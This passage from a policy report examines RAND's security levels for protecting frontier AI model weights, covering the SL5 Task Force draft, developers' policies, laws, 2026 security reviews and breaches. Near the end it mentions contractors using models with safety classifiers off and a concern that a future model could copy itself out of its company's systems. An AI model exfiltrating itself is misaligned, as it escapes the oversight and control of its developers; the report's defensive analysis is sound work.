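- Write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights.
- Move all copies of the weights to a few controlled and monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people with access.
- Harden the interfaces to the model against copying.
- Set up insider threat programmes.
- Invest in defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.
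- Hire skilled outsiders to attack the system as a real thief would.
- Adopt confidential computing.

Most of this is SL3 work. The authors thought a company that prioritized this work could complete most of it within about a year, and that confidential computing would be the hardest part.

The measures needed against the most capable states might take around five years to put in place. The authors judged SL5 impossible in 2024, even though they left out measures that would need novel research. They expected companies to need help from the national security community, and doubted the work would happen unless someone pushed for it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

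*Securing AI Model Weights* generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start on whatever takes longest, such as redesigning its data centres, while it is still completing the basics.

### A standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, works on these slow preparations. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to make US AI companies able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to.

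In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the SL5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, about when RAND's five years would run out. They wrote the draft mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. But they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the defences could easily arrive after the models they are meant to protect.

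The draft's central idea is the weight enclave, a small isolated zone for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there, and experiments that AI models devise run in confined environments elsewhere in the network. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and the company can use less of that allowance by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer.

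This design avoids one of the hardest problems in the 2024 benchmark. RAND wanted SL5 models to be able to serve the public through sealed devices, but the Task Force's network has no publicly accessible parts, so it protects a model that a company uses internally but not one that the company sells online.

It also makes training across several sites difficult. Training normally requires machines to exchange large updates constantly, but enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates on physical media once a day, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. Relaxing the rules would depend on whether long-distance encrypted links can withstand a state attacker, and they leave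 that question open.

The draft does not set the output limit, and its authors are unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections still depend on a separate processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to cause a leak. Private background checks may be too weak to catch a foreign agent, in which case companies would need government help. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, which gives outsiders less assurance than government accreditation might.

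### Fixed levels or flexible frameworks

Many security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation set its own requirements. This makes sense for most companies, because they differ widely and know their own systems best. A security team working through a fixed list can also miss a weakness specific to its own network.

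The RAND authors accept that risk. They argue for levels because companies on their own can disagree widely about what good security means, which matters more if a theft would endanger the public. They write that their benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. They think the lists are most useful for spotting a company that consistently falls short of what experts expect.

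*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that existing standards remain effective in the settings they were designed for, but still need to define model weights as critical data and use common terms for events such as weight theft.

The two approaches already overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in a NIST publication for government contractors, and the Task Force wrote its draft as a supplement to NIST's main catalogue of security controls. A company can use the levels to decide which attackers it must stop and the older frameworks to organise much of the work. The figures in the benchmarks, such as output caps and staff limits, depend on model size and current hardware, so they will probably need revision sooner than the levels themselves.

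## How companies and governments use the levels, and where companies stand

RAND's editors write that many frontier AI companies now use the standard that Karpur and his co-authors set. "Use" could mean that a company has promised to reach a certain level, recommends that level to others, or describes its likely attackers in similar terms without mentioning RAND. A company's precautions may also match the standard simply because its security team is competent. Recommendations are easier to find than promises in the largest developers' published policies.

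### Anthropic's policy

The clearest use of the levels is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July lists abilities that would make a model especially dangerous. For each, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. It names RAND's SL4 twice, both times in the advice to the industry, and names no RAND level in Anthropic's own plans.

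| If a model could... | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| stand in for the scarce experts needed to create new kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
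| automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own term and is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. An ASL is a set of precautions for models of a certain ability, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, while an SL describes which thieves a system can stop. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final study, so the similar names aren't evidence that it borrowed from RAND.

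Anthropic qualifies the SL4 recommendation by writing that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that developers inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. The security a company needs would then depend partly on whether diplomacy can bring potential attackers into such a regime.

SL4 also looks low for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 covers only those states' standard operations. They would surely make stealing such a model a top priority, and SL5 is the level that covers their top-priority operations. Anthropic also plans a research programme against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it calls "moonshot R&D for security". It doesn't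 promise to reach any particular level through this programme, though the aim sounds like SL5.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains. The third version, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Anthropic also pointed to RAND's judgement that protection against the strongest states was not yet possible and would need government help. Karpur and his co-authors wrote their study to get companies to invest more, but it became part of Anthropic's case for promising less.

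The risk of theft gives some support to the argument for matching commitments. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers have equally good models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27 percent. If one developer spends heavily to make its weights impossible to steal, that chance falls only to 19 percent, because a thief can still target the other two.

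This works less well when one developer is ahead. A thief who wants the best model then has a single target, and the leader's security matters whatever its rivals do. Dropping an unconditional promise to pause also seems easier to justify than dropping a promise to reach a security level. A pause lets competitors take the lead, while better security slows the company down but also protects its lead.

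### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also names RAND in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends security generally aligned with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. This is close to Anthropic's advice at the top end. At the lower end, Anthropic's "opportunistic theft" sounds much like theft by the professional opportunists whom SL2 should stop, although Anthropic does not use RAND's term there.

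OpenAI's rules are harder to compare. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Attack Surface, quotes a passage from the company's Preparedness Framework. The passage requires additional safety and security controls during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, even if the company never releases them. The essay's author welcomes this because company policies rarely accept that an unreleased model may need more protection than a public one. However, the passage gives neither a RAND level nor a type of attacker, and the author finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had met the requirement.

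### Laws and codes

The European Union nearly included one of RAND's levels in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, asked companies to meet at least "the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". In the final version, from July 2025, each company sets its own security goal by stating which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers in OC3, and the draft shows that the idea came from RAND, although the final version doesn't mention it.

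California's SB 53 has no such link. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. It doesn't specify a security level or a class of attacker. Any law about theft would probably mention insiders and outsiders, so that resemblance to RAND's scheme is weak evidence of a link. A developer could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

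President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights. The order came seven months before RAND's final study, so federal concern about protecting weights predates the study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that the US government would compel companies to act.

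### Influence in both directions

The experts RAND thanks by name for help with its standard include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, and Vijay Bolina, who held the same job at Google DeepMind. When those companies recommend SL4, they are using a scale that their own staff helped to shape. Their involvement probably made the benchmarks more practical, but it also makes a company's use of the levels weaker evidence of outside pressure than it looks.

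Companies also do things that match the benchmarks for their own reasons. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes developers recruiting former intelligence staff, reportedly including people from the CIA. This moves them toward RAND's SL4 benchmark, which calls for staff with this kind of experience. But a company that thinks foreign spies are targeting it would want to hire such people whether or not it had read RAND's study.

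### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report, and the reviews are not public, so the rating depends on what these unnamed people said.

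Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Rosen also explained that to do better, companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow research. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that she wants the US government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

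Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security, and said that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She is also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, so she knows the scale well but is not wholly independent of it.

Rosen and Neuberger are partly talking about different constraints. The companies have plenty of money. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, and Anthropic's in February valued it at $380 billion. They can pay for guards, special hardware and a larger security team, but money can't easily make up for the time researchers lose when they work on an isolated network, and a company in a close race may care more about that lost time. A legal requirement would help with this problem in particular, because it would slow every competitor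 it covered.

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, and Anthropic's own publications suggest a similar rating.

In its August 2026 risk report, the company conceded that it did not adequately protect models that matched or exceeded Claude Opus 4. According to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

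Anthropic and its critics therefore seem to agree that a capable state could probably steal the weights, which is the point that matters most for national security. Any real disagreement is about whether Anthropic has reached SL3 or falls just short. A company at SL3 can leave states out of scope, because SL4 is the first level designed to stop them. Leaving out insiders is harder to justify, because SL3 should stop an insider with significant access to sensitive resources. Whether Anthropic meets SL3 depends on how sophisticated an insider must be before the company counts them as out of scope.

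OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders, which may explain the phrase "at or just below". A reviewer could reasonably place a company that would stop only the syndicates either at the level or just below it.

### Problems with a single number

RAND's scale has no levels between SL2 and SL3, so a company that lacks one SL3 measure meets only the SL2 benchmark, whose threat model leaves out insiders. On a strict reading, "just below level 3" could therefore describe a system that nobody designed to resist the company's own staff, even though the phrase sounds like a near miss.

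A strict reading also gives no credit for work on higher levels. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a control that lets only approved programs run, which is part of RAND's SL4 benchmark. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems, though it does this in the network, while SL4 calls for hardware limits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reasonably counts both as progress. A company that starts early on the slowest measures will have an uneven record for years, so a list of the measures in place would describe its security better than a single level.

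The reported rating is for the companies and not for particular models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). But RAND defines its levels for systems, and one company can have many systems. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the fairest rating for a company is probably that of the least protected system holding its best model.

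The public may never see that model. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes an internal model in the August report that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends only for its own use. For cases like this, *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list all their internal models, assess what a thief could do with each, and protect any that are riskier than their best public model well enough to stop an OC4 attacker. This would be cheaper than raising everything to SL4 at once.

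The proposal does less for models that the public can already use in a restricted form. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but has broader classifiers around it. Someone who stole the weights from a server running Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

### Evidence from real incidents

Actual break-ins provide a rough check on the ratings. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. The team had three people, far fewer than the ten professionals in RAND's reference team for OC3, so the result is worrying for a company near SL3. However, attackers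 who get into a company may still be unable to take its weights, and SL3 requires a second layer of defence to stop them.

Anthropic's August report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the route within a day of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

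Worryingly, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Its August report also conceded that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Detecting insider threats is central to SL3, so these gaps are better evidence of Anthropic's security level than the misuse, in which the contractors got a model's answers but not its weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other lapses from the spring of 2026 as signs of a low security baseline. Anthropic's misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic could fairly answer that its publishing system has nothing to do with its weights, but under RAND's scheme a company can't dismiss such mistakes entirely. The SL2 benchmark calls for good practice throughout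 the company, partly because an attacker can start in an unimportant system and work inwards.

### Who could verify a level

A reviewer without inside access can sometimes show that a company misses a benchmark, because one missing measure is enough. Showing that a company meets one is much harder, because many SL3 requirements involve details only an insider can check, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether the limits on output work. Even a full inspection would show only whether the company meets the benchmark. To find out whether a system would stop a crime syndicate, a comparably capable team has to attack it.

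Anthropic's policy provides for outside review, but not of this kind. The company must commission a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. The reviewers must be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is a different skill from testing a data centre. They comment on the report's evidence and reasoning. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and explicitly excludes whether the results were good.

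Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for an external review at any time. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one. He was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's systems, a risk that a security rating based on human attackers does not cover.

Neither the European code nor SB 53 requires an assessor to certify a RAND level. A credible assessor would need confidential access to the company's systems and permission to publish at least the overall result. For SL4 and SL5, the assessor would also need to know what the leading intelligence services can currently do, and much of that is classified. Rosen's request for government help therefore applies to measuring security as well as improving it.
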